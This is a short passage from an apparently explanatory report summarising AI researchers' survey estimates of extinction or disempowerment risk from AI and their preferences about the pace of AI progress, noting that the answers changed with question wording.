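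Participants gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other participants, who were asked only about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower case can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so many participants probably didn't have a settled estimate, and the wording affected their answers. The means were well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

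In 2023, the researchers also split fairly evenly over the best pace for AI progress. Roughly 35% said that slower progress than the current rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current rate and 38% chose faster progress.

All of these answers predate the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of 2026, so they can't show whether either changed anyone's mind.
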